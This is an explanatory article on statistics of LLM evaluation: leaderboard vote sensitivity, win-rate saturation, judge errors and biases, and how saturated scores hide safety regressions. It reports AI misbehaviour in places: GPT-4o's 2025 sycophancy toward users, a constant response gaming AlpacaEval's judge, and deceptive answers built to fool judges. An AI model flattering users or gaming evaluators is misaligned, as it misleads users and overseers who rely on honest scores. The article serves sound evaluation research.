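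A variant could also be better only at the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors submit. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was 70% Arena conversations, its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without Arena conversations. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. As Arena pointed out, Arena-Hard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain on Arena itself.

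Arena and the researchers report similar shares of data for open models once models with downloadable weights are included. Arena put the share at 40.9% and said the researchers had put it at 8.8%. The researchers' final paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this, and much of the evidence comes from data that others can check.

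### Rankings that depend on a few votes

When two models are almost level, very few votes can decide which ranks higher. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change which model ranked first by deleting five votes or reversing three, choosing those with the greatest influence on the result. Changing up to 30 votes at random hardly affected the overall ranking.

The number of votes needed varied widely between datasets. Changing the leader took 50 deletions in Arena's image data and 179 in its web development data. Meeting a stricter test, which required the overtaking model's confidence interval to lie entirely above the other's, took about 13 times as many changes on average. The results are a good reason not to treat a narrow lead as real, but they don't suggest that a few votes could move a mid-ranking model to the top. They are more worrying as evidence about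 manipulation, since someone trying to promote a model would choose the most influential votes.

### Differences between languages

One overall ranking can also hide disagreement between groups of users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The ranks of the top five models within language families differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Splitting the votes by task made much less difference than splitting them by language.

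Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. The researchers report that about 70% of decisive votes cancel out, with each vote for model A over model B offset by a vote for B over A. The same figure could arise even if all voters had the same tastes. If the stronger model in each pair won 65% of the votes, the 35% it lost would cancel an equal number of its wins, so 70% of all votes would cancel.

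They also report that scores are far more spread out within language groups, which they interpret as a sign of agreement. But their analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, and linking 52 models takes at least 51 comparisons. Small groups often contain models with no wins or no losses, whose estimated strengths can become extreme. Randomly formed groups had smaller spreads, so language probably matters, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

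Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set predicts it confidently enough, so two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between models could cover every vote. A fairer test would choose a ranking for each voter in advance, for example by language, and check it on new votes.

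The paper also understates the differences between leading models. It converts a 50-point gap on Arena into a 53% win rate, but the Elo formula gives 57%.

### A ceiling set by the prompts

Varied opponents prevent the kind of saturation that affected the first AlpacaEval, but win rates can still saturate on particular types of prompt, even well below 100%.

Suppose 40% of prompts are so easy that Gemini 4 Carbon and the 2023 version of GPT-4 answer them equally well, and the rest are so hard for GPT-4 that it always loses. Gemini's win rate would be 80%, as Arena's scores predict. A much better model would also have a win rate of 80%, because Gemini already wins all the hard prompts and the easy ones leave no room for improvement. Real prompts don't divide so neatly, but in general the highest possible win rate is 100% minus half the share of prompts on which the two models are equal. Each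 vote would still have an information value of 0.16 under the p(1 − p) formula, even though the votes could no longer reflect any improvement.

Opponents of intermediate strength partly solve the problem of saturated win rates. If three successive models are each 100 points stronger than the one before, the last will be 300 points ahead of the original model, with a predicted win rate of 85% against it. The last model can reach this rating even if its win rate in direct comparisons with the original model would never exceed 80%. The ratings may still rank the new models correctly, but the predicted win rate against the original model would be wrong.

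Intermediate opponents can't help separate the leading models on a prompt that they all answer equally well. As models improve, there will be more prompts like this, and a larger share of votes will be ties or matters of taste. Arena addresses this by publishing separate leaderboards for harder prompts. Its Hard category contains about a third of all prompts, and its Expert category, introduced in November 2025, contains 5.5%. Arena says that Expert prompts separate models more sharply.

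The Expert leaderboard uses only 5.5% of the votes, which makes its margins of error about 4.3 times as wide as those of the main leaderboard. The gaps between models would therefore have to be about 4.3 times as large for it to distinguish them as well as the main one does. For Hard prompts, gaps about 1.7 times as large would be enough. Filtering also cannot supply the kinds of prompt that visitors rarely submit, including many that would test a model's safety.

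## What the judge can and cannot distinguish

The information formula p(1 − p) assumes that the judge always recognises the better answer. Real judges, whether people or AI models, sometimes pick the worse one. These mistakes do the most damage when one model should win almost every comparison.

### How judge errors lower the ceiling

Let p now be the win rate that a perfect judge would record, and suppose the actual judge reverses each verdict with probability e. A model gets a win when its answer is better and the judge is right, which has probability (1 − e)p, or when its answer is worse and the judge is wrong, which has probability e(1 − p). Together these give

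observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e)p

Even a perfect model is therefore expected to score only 1 − e, which is 95% if e is 5%. With the same e, a model with a true win rate of 99% is expected to score 94.1%. An evaluator who treated that score as the true win rate would put the model's lead at 481 Elo points instead of 798.

The errors also reduce the information about the rating gap. If q is the observed win rate, its slope with respect to the gap is (1 − 2e)p(1 − p), and the Fisher information is the square of that slope divided by the variance of the verdict:

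I = (1 − 2e)² × [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

| True win rate | Observed win rate with 5% errors | Information with a perfect judge | Information with 5% errors | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 19% |
| 90% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.054 | 39% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.0475 | 0.021 | 55% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 0.0099 | 0.0014 | 86% |

The last row is so poor because nearly all the information in a lopsided evaluation comes from the losses. At a true win rate of 99%, the judge records losses on 5.9% of prompts, made up of real losses on 0.95% and wins misjudged as losses on 4.95%. About five in six recorded losses are therefore judge errors, which give no information about the model.

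Suppose two models are 50 Elo points apart and the weaker one beats a common opponent 99% of the time. Separating them takes about 22,100 comparisons per model with a perfect judge and about 171,000 with a judge that errs 5% of the time. Against an evenly matched opponent, the same error rate raises the requirement only from 760 to 940.

### Correcting for known errors

An evaluator who knows the error rate can reverse the formula:

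true win rate = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with a confidence interval, for the share of answers that a judge marks correct. The correction allows for a judge that makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that win rates have the same bias.

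Near the ceiling, the correction is sensitive to small errors in e, the judge's error rate. Suppose the observed win rate is 94.1%. If e is 5%, the true rate is 99%. If e is 4%, the true rate is 97.9%, which lowers the model's lead by about 130 Elo points. If the evaluator assumes e is 6%, the formula gives 100.1%, which is impossible. Estimating a 5% error rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,900 verdicts with known right answers.

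*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows the same difficulty with real judges and human labels. The simple correction produced intervals too wide to be useful, although newer statistical methods did better. In some cases, leaving the scores uncorrected was worse because the usual confidence interval never contained the win rate from the human labels.

More prompts reduce random error but not a judge's bias towards one side. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example with pass rates. A system's true pass rate rises from 63% to 65% in a new version. The judge correctly passes 90% of the old version's successes but only 87% of the new version's, and wrongly passes 5% of failures from either. The recorded pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points instead of rising by two. With enough tasks, the evaluator would become confident that the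 new version was worse.

### Mistakes concentrate on close pairs

Judges find some pairs much harder than others, so a single error rate is a simplification. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. They used 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

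| Judge | Inconsistent verdicts, easy set | Inconsistent verdicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from only 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures also include ordinary disagreement.

These inconsistency rates don't measure how often the judge is wrong. A judge counts as inconsistent even if it declares a tie in one order and a win in the other, and when two answers are equally good, neither is the right winner. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most inconsistency and that even a well-calibrated judge would often be inconsistent on them.

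When the baseline is weak, most pairs are easy to judge, so the judge's error rate is probably below its average. But at a true win rate of 99%, even a 1% error rate halves the information.

### What swapping the order fixes

When a judge can't tell which answer is better, the position of the answers often decides the verdict. *Pair Difficulty Matters* summarises earlier research showing that position affects verdicts far more when the answers are close in quality than when they are far apart.

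The size of the effect varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 pairs of verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such pairs, and it favored the second summary much less strongly. Long answers can be especially difficult to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o mini did so for 78.7% in another.

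The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues suggested a cautious version that counts any disagreement as a tie. *mimeo* (2026) instead averages the two scores, so a win and a tie give 0.75. It also reports position consistency, the share of pairs on which the two verdicts agree.

If the verdicts are graded, the evaluator can separate the judge's preference for the candidate from its preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the candidate preference but leaves the position preference unchanged. Suppose the score is +1 when the candidate comes first and 0 when it comes second. Half the difference, +0.5, is the preference for the candidate, and half the sum, also +0.5, is the preference for first place.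 By this measure, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges slightly favoured second place but still followed quality, while a Nemotron judge's verdicts depended mainly on which answer came first.

Swapping prevents position from favouring either model, but it does not raise the ceiling. Suppose the judge follows position on a share f of prompts. The candidate wins in one order and loses in the other, so each of those prompts counts as half a win. Its overall win rate is then f/2 + (1 − f)p, which is the error formula with e = f/2. A judge that follows position on 10% of prompts therefore caps the win rate at 95%, as a 5% error rate does.

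The evaluator at least learns which prompts are affected. Discarding them would raise the ceiling, but the two answers are close on many of them, so the remaining win rate would exaggerate the stronger model's lead.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

Swapping the order of the answers can't correct a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is still longer whichever comes first. Suppose extra length raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5. Between two equal models, that lifts the more verbose one's win rate from 50% to 62%. A model that already wins 98% of the time rises only to 98.8%, but both changes are worth 87 Elo points.

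Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much answer length affected win rates on AlpacaEval. They asked the benchmark's baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed answers 64.3%, a difference of about 313 Elo points.

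Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts each verdict:

P(candidate wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the candidate's overall advantage over the baseline. The instruction term lets that advantage vary with how difficult each instruction is for the baseline. For the length term, the researchers divide the difference in length by its standard deviation, apply the tanh function, and multiply the result by a coefficient estimated separately for each model. Because tanh flattens out, an extremely long answer gains little over a long one.

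After fitting the regression, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, recalculates the chance of winning on each of the 805 instructions, and averages the results. The baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself, and the two win rates in a pair still add up to 100%. A mild penalty on the length coefficient guards against developers truncating a model's worst answers to make the regression attribute their losses to length.

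The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out useful material. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

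A judge can still be easy to fool when win rates are controlled for length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a constant response unrelated to the instructions achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Arena's style control

Human voters also respond to presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a similar correction for Arena's votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. For each vote, they record the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They then divide the difference between the two answers' values for each feature by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

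The Bradley-Terry regression includes these four values alongside the models. Each feature has a coefficient for its average effect on votes, and the models' strengths account for the rest. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The correction can also remove credit a model has earned. If a model works through a problem step by step, its answer is longer and more likely to be right, and the votes alone can't show whether the length or the correctness persuaded the voter. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials as the next step. The same objection applies to AlpacaEval's correction.

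### When both answers are right

Benchmarks with known answers can show what judges do when neither answer is more correct. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) removed the multiple-choice options from five such benchmarks and had AI judges compare models' answers without seeing the answer key. In almost 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong.

On those pairs, superficial features had a large effect. Remeli and Hardt found that the judge's preference could move from 81% to 29% depending on whether an answer kept repeating itself after giving its result. The effect disappeared when only one answer was right, which is good evidence that style decides more verdicts when there is no visible difference in correctness.

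The pairwise rankings were still accurate on four of the benchmarks, where they misordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs relative to true accuracy. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a fairly weak judge misordered 20% of model pairs when it compared answers and 38% when it marked each answer right or wrong. Even a ranking based only on pairs of equally correct answers had a Kendall's τ of 0.68 with true accuracy, compared with about 0.8 for all answer pairs. Superficial features apparently helped because more accurate models also tended to write answers with the features judges preferred.

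That link can fail. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on ordinary answers and on pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look good. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human choice.

| Judge and method | Ordinary pairs | Deceptive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comparing | 69.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o, scoring separately | 52.3% | 87.8% |
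| GPT-4o mini, comparing | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, scoring separately | 61.7% | 78.1% |

Comparing answers directly was more accurate than judging them separately on ordinary pairs, but less accurate on deceptive ones. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge's explanation accurately described the worse answer's faults, yet the judge still chose that answer. When GPT-4o mini assessed each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy rose to 78.1% on deceptive pairs but fell slightly on ordinary ones.

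Two judges may also agree and both be wrong. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges' ratings of advice correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers and 0.36 when they scored each answer separately. For overall quality, however, separate scores were fairly consistent, so how much comparison helps depends on what the judge is assessing.

### Information left in correct answers

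A benchmark may still be useful after every leading model scores 100% if a judge can rank models whose answers are all correct. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested this with transcripts, the full records of how models solved tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They called a task saturated if the three strongest older models had all solved it. The judge saw only correct transcripts from saturated tasks. The researchers used the harder, unsaturated tasks to measure each model's true ability. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

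For each pair of transcripts, an AI judge said which came from the more capable model, once in each order. The judge was itself one of the older models. The researchers turned the verdicts into predictions in three steps:

1. They calculated the log-odds of winning for each pair of models, adding one win and one loss to avoid infinite values.
2. They used pairs of older models, whose abilities they knew, to estimate how much the log-odds rose for each unit of ability.
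3. They used that rate to place each newer model relative to the older ones, then took a weighted average of the estimates.

For example, if a new model wins 75 of 100 comparisons with an older one, the adjusted log-odds are ln(76/26), or 1.07. If one unit of ability normally raises the log-odds by 0.5, the new model is about 2.1 units stronger.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores alone | 1.37 |
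| Scoring each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Text embeddings (numerical summaries) | 1.01 |
| Length, word choice and similar features | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging therefore reduced the squared error 5.3-fold compared with benchmark scores alone, and the typical miss fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. This comparison favors pairwise judging because, with every visible answer correct, benchmark scores alone could predict only that each new model would equal the average older one, and new models are usually better than that. The advantage over scoring transcripts separately, a squared error of 0.26 against 1.01, is more impressive because both methods used the same transcripts.

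On one physics question, GPT-OSS 20B and the stronger GLM-5.2 both gave the right answer, and both transcripts scored 6 out of 10 when judged separately. In direct comparison, the judge chose GLM-5.2 whichever transcript came first, because that model had derived the result instead of recalling it. Each time, the judge missed a false statement in the derivation. It picked the stronger model by recognising a style of work associated with ability, without checking that the work was sound.

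Predictions from length and other simple features were much worse, so length alone does not explain the results. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in science, coding and cybersecurity. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat benchmark scores for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method was much less reliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to improve on benchmark scores in four of ten half-year periods. It failed worst in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text only halved the error. The researchers had learned to interpret the judge's preferences using older models, and that interpretation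 no longer held for models that worked differently.

The result also depends on what counts as saturated. The main test included some tasks that weaker models could still fail. On only the tasks that every model had solved, the pairwise error rose from 19% to 49% of the error from benchmark scores alone, and in science it slightly exceeded the error from scores alone. Adding more transcripts sometimes made predictions worse, as expected if the judge has a systematic bias. Pairwise judging cost $55–105 per half-year group, compared with $2–7 for separate scores.

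### A cheaper way to rank near-tied models

Much of the cost comes from comparing so many pairs. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce this cost with a knockout tournament. It took eight models with similar scores on each of four benchmarks, covering code, school mathematics, general knowledge and software tool use.

For each task, a judge sorts all eight answers into rough tiers, which are used to arrange the matches so that strong answers don't meet too early. It decides each match by voting on fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity. After each round, the same AI model adds more detailed questions to the checklist, based on what separated the answers so far. On one coding task, a vague question about untested details became a check on whether the program rejected 3.0 as an integer. The final ranking combines the results from all tasks.

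The table shows each method's rank correlation with a full comparison of all pairs.

| Method | Judge calls per task | Code | Mathematics | Knowledge | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | 0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Scoring answers separately | 8 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Knockout with a fixed checklist | 8 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| SEAL | 11.89 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

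SEAL also picked the same winner as the full comparison on all four benchmarks, with 11.89 calls per task instead of 28. On the coding benchmark, it cost $59 instead of $174.

These correlations show that SEAL is a good shortcut to the full comparison, but not that its rankings are right, because the same judge, GPT-5.5, produced both. The negative correlation in mathematics may be chance, since the eight models' scores were nearly tied. It could also mean that the judge rewarded clear explanations over right answers. Unlike the transcript study, SEAL did not test its rankings on harder tasks. Its advantage over separate scoring is modest, and it has none on the coding benchmark.

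### Why saturated tasks can still be informative

The transcript study is consistent with the finding that saturated win rates contain little information, because the two concern different comparisons. When two models both answer correctly on a saturated benchmark, a judge who compares their work may still find a difference. Each verdict can be informative because the winner is uncertain beforehand. When a strong model faces a weak baseline, the winner is easy to predict, so even a perfect judge adds little information.

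Models X and Y beat their baseline 97% and 98% of the time. If the judge reverses 5% of verdicts, showing that Y is better takes about 13,000 comparisons per model against the baseline. Suppose direct comparisons between X and Y are much harder to judge, and the judge reverses 20% of them. Y's observed win rate over X falls from 60% to 56%, but about 520 direct comparisons are still enough to show that Y is better.

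That calculation assumes the mistakes are random. If X always writes longer answers and the judge decides 30% of the comparisons by length alone, Y wins 60% of the other 70%, or 42% overall. X then appears better, and further comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain. The evaluator can detect this bias by testing the judge on pairs where the better answer is known to be the shorter one.

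## How saturation hides safety regressions

A safety regression occurs when a new model version behaves less safely than the one before it, for example by giving dangerous medical advice more often. An evaluator who tracks only a win rate can miss one for four reasons. The first is saturation, which can compress a large decline in safety into a small fall in the score when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. The other three can apply at any win rate: a long test can dilute a decline that affects few prompts, the benchmark can omit the behaviour altogether, or the judge can prefer the less safe answer.

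### Compression

Suppose a new version is one logit (174 Elo points) weaker than the old one on every kind of prompt. Against an opponent that the old version beat 73% of the time, its win rate falls to 50%, an obvious drop. Against a weak baseline that the old version beat 98.2% of the time, its win rate falls only to 95.3%, which still looks excellent. The new version would pass a release rule requiring a win rate of at least 95% against that baseline.

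The table shows how many comparisons are needed to detect the decline, using the same test as in earlier sections (two-sided 5% level, 80% power) and independent samples of prompts.

| True decline | Close opponent (73% before), per version | Weak baseline (98.2% before), per version | New version directly against old, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logit | 66 | 570 | 35 |
| A quarter of a logit | 1,210 | 12,600 | 505 |

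An evaluator with 805 prompts would therefore probably detect the one-logit decline even against the weak baseline if they ran a significance test, but they would probably miss the smaller decline. If the judge reverses 5% of verdicts, detecting the one-logit decline requires about 1,630 comparisons against the weak baseline, up from 570, but only 83 against the close opponent, up from 66.

### Dilution

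Few regressions affect every prompt equally. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's prompts concern safety, which is 16 prompts out of 805, and the new version's win rate on them falls from 95% to 60%. That is a serious failure, but it adds only five or six losses. The overall win rate falls by 0.7 percentage points, which is about one standard error with 805 prompts. If the new version also improved from 95% to 95.7% on everything else, the overall win rate would not fall.

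The evaluator would need about 16,200 prompts per version, with the same mix of topics, to detect a fall of 0.7 points from 95%. If the evaluator looked only at safety prompts, about 20 per version would be enough.

Dilution doesn't depend on saturation. The same change would also lower a 50% win rate by 0.7 points, and would be harder to detect there because the standard error is 1.8 points instead of 0.8.

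### Omission

Some evaluations leave out safety-relevant behaviour by design. Before ranking models on Inclusion Arena, a leaderboard that collects votes inside everyday apps, Wang and colleagues remove failed responses, such as garbled text, and refusals, such as "Sorry, I can't help you."

Leaving out comparisons in which either model refused makes sense for a ranking of useful answers, but it removes much of the evidence about safety. Suppose one version of a model refuses every request for help with a scam, and the next version complies. The old version's refusals were left out of the ranking, but the new version's answers are included whenever the opponent also complied, and they can win. The ranking therefore doesn't penalize the model for becoming less safe. It wouldn't penalize excessive caution either, since a model that refused half of all reasonable requests would be ranked on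 the other half.

AlpacaEval leaves safety out of both its choice of prompts and the question it puts to the judge. Its documentation says that the benchmark measures how well models follow instructions, not the risks they could cause, and that it should not be used to decide whether a model is ready for release. It also says that a small gap between an open model and ChatGPT does not show that the open model is safe to deploy. A developer who used AlpacaEval to judge safety anyway could have a perfectly matched baseline and thousands of prompts, and still learn almost nothing about harm.

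### When the judge prefers the worse behaviour

The judge may see the unsafe behaviour and prefer it. Suppose a quarter of users want reassurance, and a new version flatters them. If those users choose the flattering answer 70% of the time and the other users split evenly, the new version wins 55% of all comparisons. With 1,000 votes, that is more than three standard errors above 50%, so the regression looks like an improvement.

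Something like this happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company considered this a safety concern because of the possible effects on mental health and emotional reliance.

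The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. According to an earlier account, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

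Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
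- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company relied on good numbers despite a few people's unease. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday night, OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

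This was a case of the wrong criterion, made worse by an omission, and does not show saturation. OpenAI's accounts give no win rate near 100%, and an A/B test normally compares a new version with the one already in use, which is about as close a match as possible. A stronger baseline would not have helped, and a larger A/B test would probably have made the case for launching look better.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised stronger guardrails for honesty and more evaluations for problems beyond sycophancy.

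The May 2025 account concluded that no launch is small, and the company's later documents are consistent with that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published for an incremental update in October, has separate sections on jailbreaks, mental health, hallucinations, deception and answers to users under 18.

### Win rates and safety on the same models

The GPT-4o accounts contain no figures, so they cannot show how far preference and safety diverged. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores for both at several stages of training. Developers usually start with supervised training on example answers, then use preference tuning, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers, and finish with reinforcement learning. The table's win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, and higher safety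 scores are better.

| Model | Stage | Win rate | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct | Supervised | 42.2% | 92.1 |
| 32B Instruct | Preference tuning | 69.7% | 88.9 |
| 32B Instruct | Final | 59.8% | 89.5 |
| 7B Instruct | Supervised | 21.8% | 89.5 |
| 7B Instruct | Preference tuning | 43.3% | 89.9 |
| 7B Instruct | Final | 40.9% | 87.6 |
| 32B Think | Supervised | 69.1% | 64.8 |
| 32B Think | Preference tuning | 78.6% | 65.3 |
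| 32B Think | Final (version 3.0) | 74.2% | 68.8 |
| 32B Think | Final (version 3.1) | 69.1% | 83.6 |

Preference tuning raised the 32B Instruct model's win rate by the equivalent of about 200 Elo points, while its safety score fell by 3.2 points. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, the win rate fell by five points while the safety score rose by almost 15. The Think model's supervised and final versions have identical win rates, but their safety scores differ by nearly 19 points.

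An outside audit of the 7B models found a larger regression than the developers' score suggests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the models harmful requests and had an AI judge label each answer safe or unsafe. On AILuminate, a set of 1,200 such requests, the 7B Instruct model's unsafe rate was 4.8% after supervised training and 9.8% in the final version. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On a second set, SORRY-Bench, the rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.9%.

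Preference tuning slightly improved the 7B Instruct model's score on the developers' safety tests, but the audit by Latif and colleagues found that it increased unsafe answers. The audit's exact rates deserve some caution because an AI judge labelled one answer per request, but the conflict shows how much a safety score depends on the choice of prompts and judge.

Training for preference doesn't always make a model less safe. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) describes a tuning method that gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an AlpacaEval win rate 7.2 points higher than rival methods did, and a share of harmless responses 3.4 points higher. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, at least in agents that use software tools.

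In the Olmo data, AlpacaEval win rates fail to reflect safety because AlpacaEval was measuring something else. The win rates are between 22% and 79%, so saturation cannot explain the failure.

The results in *SHARD* (2026) are closer to saturation. It compared seven models before and after tuning with a method called HHTune, scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. On harmlessness, nearly all the verdicts were ties, and neither side won more than 3.1% of comparisons for any model. The paper concludes that HHTune does not make the models less safe. But a tie can mean that both answers were harmless or that they were equally harmful, so only the few decisive verdicts are evidence of whether safety changed. A model that became harmful on an extra 2% of prompts could produce results like these.

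There appears to be no public case in which saturation alone concealed a safety regression. Proving one would require win rates near 100% for both versions, a measured decline in safety, and evidence that an opponent closer in strength would have revealed the decline. Developers rarely publish all three. Saturation necessarily compresses differences in win rate, but there is no good evidence on how often this has misled anyone about safety.

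### Comparing a new version with the last one

The simplest safeguard against compression is to compare the new version directly with the one it replaces. A one-logit decline then lowers the new version's win rate from 50% to 27%, which is easy to notice.

The previous release is also a useful baseline for absolute safety tests. Google's internal tests found that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 4.1% more unsafe text and 9.6% more unsafe image captions than its predecessor, according to *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

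In a more recent example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant of OpenAI's model with the company's separate biological filters switched off. The variant rarely refused requests on one biosafety test, although earlier models had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test. Variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout, so the regression affected only one layer of protection. The same model remained highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, so a test of ability alone would not have revealed the problem.

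A comparison with the previous release cannot show that either version is safe, because the two tie if both give the same dangerous answer. The result also depends on the judge's criterion, as it did in OpenAI's A/B tests.

Small declines can also accumulate. A version that wins 48% of comparisons with its predecessor is about 14 Elo points weaker, and detecting this difference takes about 4,900 comparisons. After ten such releases, the original version would beat the latest one about 69% of the time. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping one old release as a second reference.

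### Reporting safety categories separately

Separate scores for each kind of risk prevent dilution. They also show when a model improves in one category and gets worse in another, which can happen even in safety training. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested whether models detect hidden hazards in requests that aren't openly malicious. Qwen3-4B scored 0.58 before safety tuning, 0.49 after tuning on one set of safety preferences, and 0.30 after tuning on another. The tuned models became very sensitive to openly malicious requests but less sensitive to dangerous consequences, so an average of the two skills could have stayed the same.

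Each category needs enough prompts. Two unsafe answers out of 50 give an unsafe rate of 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Splitting a small test into many categories therefore keeps a regression in one category from being diluted in the overall rate, but makes each category's rate imprecise. Testing more categories also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and the evaluator tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

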